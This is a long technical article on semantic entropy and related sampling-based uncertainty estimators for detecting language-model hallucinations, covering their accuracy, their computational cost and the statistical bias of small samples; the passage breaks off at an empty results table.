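# Semantic uncertainty from repeated sampling: decoding cost, prompt wording and fair comparison with other error detectors

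## How repeated sampling measures uncertainty about meaning

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its false answers are as fluent as its true ones, so readers can't easily tell them apart by wording alone. An uncertainty estimator scores an answer, or the question behind it, by how likely the model is to be wrong. When the score is high, a system can decline to answer, warn the user or look the matter up. One family of estimators samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The central method in this family is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised it and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*.

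### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Each pass of this kind is one decoding step. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

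$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. A complete output drawn this way is called a sampled answer.

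Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 0.1 the first token's probability is above 0.99. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

### Entropy over words and entropy over meanings

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

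Entropy over a model's exact answer strings can overstate its uncertainty about meaning, because it counts different wordings of the same answer as separate outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues call this measure naive entropy. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, and the model is unsure which city is correct. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model puts 0.9 of its probability on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before taking the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

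Answer length causes a second distortion. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.35, while an answer of twenty such tokens has a probability of 0.12, even though every token was equally likely. The usual remedy is length normalization, which replaces the sum of the token log-probabilities with their mean. Farquhar and colleagues use it but acknowledge that it has some empirical success and little theoretical justification.

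### Semantic entropy step by step

The first step is to draw $M$ answers to the question, where $M$ is the sampling budget. In the *Nature* experiment, $M$ was ten, and all ten answers came from a single model at temperature 1, with only the random seed changing. Farquhar and colleagues also drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and they marked only this answer right or wrong. The uncertainty score therefore describes the question, and the experiment tests whether it predicts if the extra answer is correct.

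If the temperature is too low, the answers hardly vary and sampling misses alternatives, but if it is too high, the answers degenerate. With OPT, a family of open models from 2022, Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the source passage that could not be sensibly sorted by meaning. The later team did not find the method particularly sensitive to such settings.

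Next comes the clustering. Two answers belong to the same meaning cluster if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one implies the truth of the other. A second model, the entailment judge, makes the decision. It sees the question along with the answers, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, whereas "Paris" in reply to a question about the French capital asserts the same as the full sentence. The algorithm runs as follows:

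1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. The judge compares the next answer with one member of each existing cluster, in both directions.
3. If entailment holds both ways, the answer joins that cluster. If it fits none, it starts a new one.
4. The procedure repeats until every answer has a cluster.

Comparing a new answer with one member of each cluster is enough, because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues made these comparisons with DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The *Nature* paper used a prompted GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers.

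The third step adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster $C_i$ and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. The rescaling is necessary because length-normalized values are no longer true probabilities, and a cluster's total could otherwise exceed one. The last step takes the entropy over clusters:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}$$

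Many commercial models do not disclose token probabilities. For these there is discrete semantic entropy, which simply counts. If $n_i$ of the $M$ answers fall into cluster $i$, then

$$DSE(x) = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M} \log \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues use the example of asking what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. If six of ten sampled answers name G12C, three name the neighboring mutation G12D and one names something else, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The discrete entropy is then 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. Some papers, such as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), divide by this maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples share a scale from 0 to 1. The example scores 0.39 on that scale.

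The formula has changed since 2023. Kuhn and colleagues averaged the clusters' log-probabilities with equal weight, so a meaning that appeared once counted as much as one that appeared six times. For the shares above, that gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that weighting each term by its probability worked much better in practice. It also reports that tokenizer bugs made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

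To test whether such a score predicts errors, researchers label the answers right or wrong and compare the labels with the scores. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Using the number of distinct meanings as the uncertainty score gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, with 0.66 for the number of meanings and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

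### Errors in the clustering

Every step after the second takes the clusters as given. *Position* (2026), which argues that most uncertainty methods for language models amount to clustering, points out that a bad clustering breaks a single consistent belief into several groups and inflates the score. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the judge splits them into groups of seven and three, the entropy is 0.61 nats instead of 0.

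In an example from the *Nature* paper, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so two-way entailment failed and the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The opposite error hides real disagreement. In an example from OATML, the judge treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

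Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 samples by hand for each of their two datasets and found that the judge was right on about 93% for TriviaQA and 95% for CoQA. Among the garbled answers produced at temperature 1.5, it was right on only 61%. Because the judge makes errors, transitivity does not strictly hold, and the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues saw no noticeable harm from this, though their answers were mostly short.

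Semantic entropy is harder to use with longer answers because they tend to form more clusters. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and number of clusters for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. When nearly every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is close to log $M$ for every question, so it cannot distinguish between them.

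### Other ways to score sampled answers

Several methods keep the repeated sampling but process the answers differently. The smallest change is to replace the judge, as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does. It maps each answer to a point using an embedding model, a network that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then clusters the answers by the distances between their points and computes the entropy over clusters as before.

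In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) replace semantic entropy's yes-or-no clusters with degrees of similarity. They object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their method makes each answer a node in a graph and weights the links using the judge's entailment predictions. From the graph it computes a matrix $K$ of similarities, scaled so that the diagonal sums to one. The score is the von Neumann entropy, $-\mathrm{Tr}[K \log K]$, which is the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues.

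Suppose there are two answers with similarity $r$. The matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and $r/2$ off it, so its eigenvalues are $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$. Unrelated answers ($r = 0$) give a score of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is also the discrete semantic entropy of two single-answer clusters. Identical answers give 0. At $r = 0.8$ the score is 0.33, which semantic entropy cannot produce from two equally weighted clusters. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their method contains semantic entropy as a special case. In larger sets, many disconnected groups of answers yield several large eigenvalues and a high score, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains, while a fully connected graph yields one dominant eigenvalue and a low score. The kernel version needs no token probabilities, but *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal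 Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it still uses the same samples and judge.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023) describes an earlier graph method, which uses the graph to assign coordinates to the answers and takes their distance from the common center as the uncertainty. The method also gives each answer its own confidence, which semantic entropy does not.

The nearest-neighbor variant of Nguyen and colleagues does without both clusters and matrix. With $n$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a similarity function $f$, its score is

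$$SNNE = -\,\frac{\log S_1 + \log S_2 + \dots + \log S_n}{n}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j} e^{f(a_i, a_j)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a scale setting. An answer with close neighbors has a large sum $S_i$ and lowers the score, and an isolated answer raises it. The similarity can come from word overlap, from an entailment model or from embeddings. If $f$ is set so that every pair within a cluster contributes $1/n$ and every other pair contributes nothing, $S_i$ becomes the cluster's share of the answers and the formula turns back into discrete semantic entropy. On the SQuAD questions above, the new score's AUROC was 0.07 higher than that of semantic entropy.

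*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) differs more, because it scores a particular text instead of a question. In its experiments, GPT-3 wrote 238 biographical and encyclopedic passages at temperature 0, then 20 further passages per topic at temperature 1. The method compares each sentence of the main passage with each of the 20 samples and averages the results. One variant uses an entailment model's probability of contradiction, and another asks a language model to answer yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence. The other three use embedding similarity, automatically generated quiz questions and word frequencies. None of them forms clusters or computes entropy. Because the samples need to agree only with the sentence being checked and not with one another, the method suits long passages, where two samples rarely say the same thing overall.

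### Estimators that read other signals

Alternatives to repeated sampling estimate uncertainty from other signals. Depending on the method, they require access to the model's internals, labeled examples, or extra text.

**Sequence log-probability** is the simplest. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer already produced, or uses only that of the least likely token. It needs token probabilities but no additional answers, so it is a single-pass estimator. Manakul and colleagues found it a strong baseline on their GPT-3 passages. Its weakness, which motivated semantic entropy, is that an unusual phrasing of a true fact looks like doubt. However, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that it can in principle catch an error the model makes every time, if the model still gives that answer a low probability.

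With **P(True)**, a model grades its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of the first. A second version also listed five sampled answers in the prompt, including the one being judged, which helped considerably on short-answer tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated (they did not match how often the answers were right) and tended to be near 50%. P(True) therefore needs the probability of one token and, to work well, some labeled examples. Only the basic version avoids extra sampling; the version in the *Nature* study drew $M$ answers, as semantic entropy did, and put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt.

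**Stated confidence** requires only text. The user asks how sure the model is, and the model writes "90%" or "almost certain". This works with any chat system and doesn't require a second answer, though some later versions add resampling to improve it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes such statements as often overconfident.

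**Hidden-state probes** are small classifiers that use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while producing text, to predict whether its answer is right. They can also be trained to predict semantic entropy. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of labeled questions, but applying it to each new question adds almost no computation. A probe may work less well on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Kadavath and colleagues tested a related method, retraining the whole model to predict "P(IK)", the probability that it knows the answer. Trained on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, but only 0.624 on grade-school math problems and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a story passage.

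Liang and colleagues measured how much a model's token probabilities and hidden states add to the information in its sampled answers. They first trained classifiers on features of one greedy answer and 20 sampled ones, then added these internals. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.908 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.882 to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The meanings of the answers already provided most of the usable signal, but obtaining it required generating 20 extra answers.

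### The 2024 experiment

The result that made semantic entropy well known comes from an earlier generation of models. Farquhar and colleagues tested six: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences and without any source passage, because they made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. GPT-4 labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer.

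| Estimator | Mean AUROC over 30 model–dataset pairs | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | Ten answers, token probabilities, entailment judge |
| P(True) | 0.698 | Ten answers, solved examples in the prompt |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 | Ten answers, token probabilities |
| Regression on embeddings | 0.687 | Hidden states, 400 labeled training questions |

An AUROC of 0.790 means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the method rates the right answer as more uncertain. The lead of roughly 0.1 was consistent, and semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The discrete version did about as well as the standard one. Naive entropy used the same kind of sampling, so its lower score is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning improves error detection.

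The comparison with the regression is weaker evidence, because that baseline was a plain logistic classifier on the final hidden state, trained on a few hundred examples. Its score is a poor guide to what a better probe could do. It did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the *Nature* paper predicts that it will become more competitive.

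They also tried longer text, using 21 short biographies by GPT-4. A model split each biography into factual claims, because a resampled sentence might cover a different part of the person's life. This gave 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, the model then wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the claim's score was the average discrete entropy over its questions, with the original claim included among the answers. This method beat both P(True) and simply asking whether the claim was likely to be true. The authors attribute most of the remaining mistakes to poorly targeted questions.

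### Errors that do not vary

Semantic entropy can only detect errors when the sampled answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations, which are wrong answers that would have been different with another random seed. If a model learned a common misconception from its training data, it will repeat it in every sample and the semantic entropy will be zero. The method also misses systematic reasoning mistakes and deliberate deception. Farquhar and colleagues exclude all three kinds of error from their claims.

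Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect of this exclusion. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they counted the error as self-consistent. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on the other errors, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions.

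| Estimator | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Hidden-state probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition. An error counts as repeated only when every sample agrees, so its entropy is close to zero, and a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best get the same score as a right one. The results for the other detectors are more informative. Every detector got worse on repeated errors, including those that never compare samples, but the probes kept a good part of their accuracy.

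How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a regression that could detect other kinds. That inference is weak because the regression was so simple. Tan and colleagues counted errors directly in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. In those families, repeated sampling can therefore detect a smaller share of mistakes as models get larger. Self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Consistent with this, adding a probe on a second model's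 hidden states improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models.

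## What the extra answers cost

To score one answer with semantic entropy, the model has to write more answers to the same question, and the entailment judge has to compare them. Calculating the entropy adds almost no overhead because it is arithmetic on a few numbers. The rest of the overhead depends on how many answers the model writes, how long they are and which judge compares them. It also depends on whether it is measured in computation, money or waiting time.

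### Counting tokens and comparisons

If each answer is 20 tokens long, the answer being judged takes 20 decoding steps and ten sampled answers take another 200. The model therefore generates 220 output tokens per question instead of 20, or eleven times as many. The sentences in the *Nature* experiment were a little longer, averaging 96 characters, or roughly 24 to 32 tokens.

Sampling ten extra answers multiplies the number of generated tokens by eleven whatever the answer length, but longer answers add more tokens. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), a complete sentence takes about six times as many tokens as the briefest possible answer. Ten sampled answers of three tokens each add 30 tokens to a question, while ten 18-token sentences add 180.

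The separate low-temperature answer is optional. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) instead use the clusters' confidence scores to pick the final answer. They report that this separates right answers from wrong ones better than using a separate greedy answer. It also requires one fewer generation, which reduces the total in the example to 200 tokens.

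The number of comparisons depends on how far the answers disagree. Each new answer goes to one member of each existing cluster in turn until it finds a match. If all ten answers agree, there is only ever one cluster and the judge makes 9 pair checks. If all ten differ, the tenth answer alone needs 9 checks, and the total is 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. Every pair check runs in both directions, so the judge makes between 18 and 90 one-way entailment calls. (A program that skips the second direction once the first has failed needs fewer.)

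Most questions fall between these extremes. Suppose the procedure opens $k$ clusters and the $r$-th one ends up with $n_r$ answers. The answer that opens the $r$-th cluster has failed $r-1$ checks, and each later member needs $r$ checks to reach it, so the total is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} r\,n_r - k$$

For the sotorasib example, with clusters of six, three and one, this gives 12 pair checks if the largest cluster opens first and 22 if it opens last. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the shortcut of checking one representative per cluster. Some of its runs also cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens, which limits the compute per call but can remove the part where two long answers differ.

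Whether these calls add much computing time depends on the judge. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which they described as having 1.5 billion parameters, with a main model of up to 30 billion. They considered that the clustering took little compute because one comparison was much faster than generating a single token with the main model. At that rate, 45 comparisons take less time than 45 decoding steps, while the sampled answers take 200 steps.

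Using a prompted language model as the judge takes more compute. The entailment prompt that Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 contains the instructions, the question and both answers, which total roughly 100 tokens for answers of this length. At that length, 18 to 90 calls process roughly 1,800 to 9,000 input tokens. Models process input faster than they generate output, and the judge replies with a single word, but at the upper end the compute used for clustering is no longer negligible.

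### What parallel sampling saves

A graphics processor (GPU) can generate the ten answers in parallel. It has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but one read is enough to produce the next token of all ten answers. Ten answers of 20 tokens each can therefore finish in about 20 steps instead of 200.

The model also needs to process the prompt only once. It stores its intermediate results for the prompt in a key-value cache, which every answer can reuse. With a 500-token prompt, eleven separate requests process 5,500 prompt tokens, and sharing the cache cuts this to 500. The model must still compute results for each answer separately, because the answers differ.

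Neither technique reduces the number of output tokens. The hardware still computes all 220, and a provider that charges by the output token bills for all of them whether the answers are generated together or one after another. Parallel sampling mainly shortens the wait, but the batch still takes as long as its longest answer, and the judge can't finish clustering before then. On a busy server, the extra answers also take up capacity that other users' requests could have used.

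Token counts are therefore a poor guide to waiting time. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out that the same token budget can take different amounts of time depending on batching, cache reuse and whether two models share a GPU. It recommends reporting the median wait and the waits for the slowest 5% and 1% of requests.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) measured how far output tokens and running time can diverge, using agents that solve problems with tools. On problems from a mathematics contest, the OpenCode agent running on Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens than the same model prompted directly, but took 49.6% longer. On a set of science questions, a different agent and model wrote more tokens than direct prompting but took less time. These times include running the tools, which plain repeated sampling doesn't need, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over, but tokens and time still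 need to be measured separately.

### Measured run times

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) timed the two main stages of semantic entropy in their Python library for uncertainty estimation. Google's Gemma 4 E2B-it, a small model, generated the answers. DeBERTa-base, a smaller model from the same family as the one Kuhn and colleagues used, compared them. All tests ran on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The team compared the library's batched version with a simple program that processes one answer or one pair of answers at a time.

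| Stage, with 20 sampled answers | One at a time | Batched | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | about 66 s | about 10 s | 6.6 |
| Clustering them | 1.66 s | 0.11 s | 14.6 |

Clustering took less than 3% of the total time in both versions, so a faster judge would hardly have shortened the wait. Hofman and colleagues describe the batched time as nearly constant between one answer and 20, but the totals fit this only loosely. The unbatched time grew roughly in proportion to the number of answers, which implies a little over 3 seconds for one. By that estimate, a batch of 20 took about three times as long as a single answer, which is far less than 20 times as long but still a delay a user would notice.

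Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) got different results in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*. To compare their own single-pass estimator with older methods, they timed semantic entropy with five sampled answers on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, using a server with eight A100 data-center GPUs. Semantic entropy added 187% to 480% to the time of ordinary answering, depending on the model and dataset. Five sampled answers would have added 500% if each had taken as long as the original.

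Cao and colleagues also timed an entropy measure that uses the same five answers but no entailment judge. In all 18 combinations, it added 92% to 98% as much time as semantic entropy did. In these tests, as in Hofman and colleagues', generating the answers accounted for nearly all the overhead.

Hofman and colleagues timed a couple of questions on one card, where a single answer leaves much of the processor idle and a batch of answers can use the spare capacity. Cao and colleagues ran thousands of questions. With Llama-3-8B, the extra work for 9,960 trivia questions took about 900 seconds, or 0.09 seconds per question. That delay is tiny compared with those on the consumer card, but it made the whole job almost six times as long. Parallel sampling spares someone waiting for one reply much of the extra time, but an operator with a long queue of questions still needs most of the extra machine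 time.

### Checking long answers

For longer texts, the biography procedure of Farquhar and colleagues repeats the sampling and clustering for every question about every claim. Producing six questions about a claim takes two prompts. Each question gets three answers, and clustering them with the original claim takes 3 to 6 pair checks.

| Operation | Per claim | For all 150 claims |
|---|---|---|
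| Prompts that ask for questions | 2 | 300 |
| Questions | 6 | 900 |
| Sampled answers | 18 | 2,700 |
| One-way entailment calls | 36 to 72 | 5,400 to 10,800 |

The 150 claims came from 21 biographies, about seven per biography. Checking an average biography took one prompt to extract the claims, about 14 to write questions and about 129 to answer them, compared with one prompt to write the biography.

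The passages averaged 442 characters, or about 110 to 150 tokens. The sampled answers were shorter still, because the model was told to use as few words as possible. But even at five tokens each, 129 answers come to about 640 tokens, several times the length of the passage being checked. Each prompt also repeats the passage up to the claim in question, so the input grows with both the length of the text and the number of claims.

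Farquhar and colleagues generated six questions instead of three because a single set of three sometimes missed obvious aspects of a fact. Their P(True) baseline also needed repeated calls. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the team ran the true-or-false prompt ten times and counted how often the answer was yes.

An alternative is to resample the whole text, as SelfCheckGPT did with 20 further passages per topic. *AGSC* (2026), a more recent method for long answers, draws five responses to each question and prompts a model to split them into individual facts. Resampling avoids writing questions for each claim, but every extra sample is as long as the original answer. For a 1,000-token answer, five samples add 5,000 output tokens before any comparison begins.

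### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and repeated sampling repeats that reasoning too. If a model reasons for 5,000 tokens and answers in 20, ten samples use 50,200 tokens to produce only 200 tokens of answers to compare. Sharing the prompt's cache saves almost nothing here, since most of the text comes after the prompt. Reusing one chain of reasoning and resampling only the final answer would take far fewer tokens, but all the answers would then rest on the same reasoning, including any mistake in it.

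Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They drew ten samples per question and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so one question could use up to 600,000 tokens. This is the maximum rather than the typical length, but it explains why they concentrated on small sampling budgets.

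The agreement score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The tasks have multiple-choice or numerical answers, so no entailment judge is needed and nearly all the computation is reasoning. The natural comparison is with the confidence the model states at the end of a single response.

| AUROC, averaged over tasks and models | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
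|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, two responses | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight responses | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |

In mathematics, seven more chains of reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.08. In science and engineering, they raised it by less than 0.02, a small gain for eight times as much text. Combining both signals did better with only two responses. The comparison is weaker evidence about semantic entropy on open questions, where answers can disagree in more ways than a multiple-choice format allows.

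Asking the model to grade its finished reasoning in a separate pass also takes extra tokens. Del and colleagues reserved up to another 60,000 for that pass and judged that the benefit didn't justify them.

Running the samples in parallel still shortens the wait. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) samples answers to vote on the best one. Batching kept most of the methods' run times within 2.5 minutes at an average of four samples per question. Adaptive schemes, however, can save tokens but lengthen the wait. The paper's own method draws a few answers first, then decides which questions get more. The second round has to wait for the first, which added a little time, most noticeably when the outputs were short. A rival method that makes a new decision before every sample was substantially slower.

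### Whether tenfold is a small price

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, estimate in their blog post that the method needs around ten times the compute of a plain answer. The estimate assumes about five sampled answers and includes the compute used to compare them. They argue that generation is cheap enough for the added reliability to be worth "the extra pennies per query". In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of AI*, senior author Yarin Gal calls the computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. The announcement gives legal and medical questions as examples.

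Kossen and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion from a similar figure. They write that a 5-to-10-fold increase in computation "hinders practical adoption" and may confine semantic entropy to the most critical uses. Jannik Kossen and Gal worked on both papers. The researchers had a reason to play down the extra computation in the first paper and to stress it in the second, which proposes a hidden-state probe as a substitute that needs less.

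The two judgments are compatible because they apply to different uses. Suppose a plain answer costs a tenth of a cent, and ten more cost a cent. A lawyer who checks 50 answers a day pays 50 cents for the extra answers, which is trivial compared with the harm from citing a case that doesn't exist. A service that checks ten million answers a day pays $100,000, mostly for questions the model would have answered correctly anyway, so it has to compare semantic entropy with other ways of spending the same money, including a single answer from a larger model.

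In defense of repeated sampling, Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2024 that a tenfold increase in computation was often comparable to having the model reason step by step, which users already accepted. This part of the defense is weaker for models that reason by default, because a single answer already includes the computation for reasoning, and repeated sampling multiplies it.

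## Statistical theory: how many answers are needed

Studies of semantic entropy typically draw about ten answers per question, because each extra answer takes more computation. They use these answers to estimate the entropy that an unlimited number of answers would give. An estimate from ten answers tends to be too low, and mistakes by the judge can raise or lower it.

### Why a small sample understates entropy

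A small sample can miss rare meanings. A meaning with probability 0.1 is absent from ten answers 35% of the time, because $0.9^{10}$ is 0.35. It takes 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agreement among ten answers is therefore only limited evidence that the model is certain. If the model gave a different meaning 26% of the time, all ten answers would still agree in about one sample in twenty.

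The discrete score also cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 2.30 nats for ten answers. A question with 20 equally likely meanings has an entropy of 3.00 nats, which no set of ten answers can reach.

Even when every meaning turns up, chance makes the shares uneven, and this usually lowers the estimate. Let $K$ be the number of meanings and $p_i$ the probability of the $i$-th. Its observed share is correct on average but varies from sample to sample, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/M$. The function $-p \log p$ curves downward, with second derivative $-1/p$, so the variation lowers its average by about half the variance times $1/p_i$, which is $(1-p_i)/(2M)$. Adding this up over all $K$ meanings gives the first-order bias:

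$$\mathbb{E}[DSE] \approx H - \frac{K-1}{2M}$$

Here $H$ is the true entropy and $\mathbb{E}[DSE]$ is the average discrete estimate over many samples of $M$ answers.

Suppose a question has four equally likely meanings, so its true entropy is log 4, or 1.386 nats. The discrete estimate averages about 1.01 with five answers and 1.22 with ten. The formula predicts 1.09 and 1.24, so it is close at ten answers. All four meanings appear in 78% of ten-answer samples, but the estimate is too low in every sample because ten answers can't split evenly four ways. The most even split, 3–3–2–2, gives 1.37.

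By the same formula, keeping the bias below 0.05 nats requires about 30 answers for four meanings and 90 for ten. The approximation is inaccurate when some meanings are so rare that the sample will probably miss them.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the shortfall on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They took the semantic entropy of 100 answers as the true value and found that discrete estimates from typical sample sizes were too low on average. Standard semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities, fell short by nearly the same amount because the probabilities only reweight meanings already in the sample.

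### Estimating how many meanings exist

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. McCabe and colleagues adapt their methods to estimate the semantic alphabet size, which is the number of different meanings a model could produce for a prompt. They then use that number to correct the entropy:

1. Count the $k$ meanings in the sample and the $f_1$ meanings that appear only once. Many one-off meanings suggest that more remain unseen. The Good–Turing rule, a standard tool in ecology, estimates the sample's coverage as $1 - f_1/M$.
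2. Divide $k$ by the coverage to get a first estimate of the alphabet size.
3. Make a second estimate from a graph of the answers, in which the judge's entailment probabilities set the strength of the links. The graph's eigenvalues give a count that rises by about one for each well-separated group. This spectral count comes from *Generating with Confidence*.
4. Take the larger estimate as the alphabet size $\hat S$. If every answer has a different meaning, the first estimate is undefined, so use the second.
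5. Set $c = k/\hat S$ and multiply each observed share $\hat p_i$ by $c$, which leaves some probability for unseen meanings. Then divide each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that probability would appear in the sample at all:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{c\,\hat p_i \log(c\,\hat p_i)}{1-(1-c\,\hat p_i)^M}$$

In the sotorasib example, ten answers fall into clusters of six, three and one. One meaning appears only once, so the coverage is 0.9 and the first estimate of the alphabet size is 3/0.9 = 3.33. If the spectral count is no larger than this, the corrected entropy is 1.06 nats, compared with 0.90 uncorrected.

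Step 2 is a rough approximation because the division treats Good–Turing coverage, which is a share of the total probability, as a share of the number of meanings. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than seen ones, so the first estimate tends to be too low.

The table shows the mean squared error of ten-answer estimates, averaged over the five models. The middle column uses the Good–Turing coverage alone as $c$, and the last uses the full procedure.

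| Dataset | No correction | Good–Turing only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
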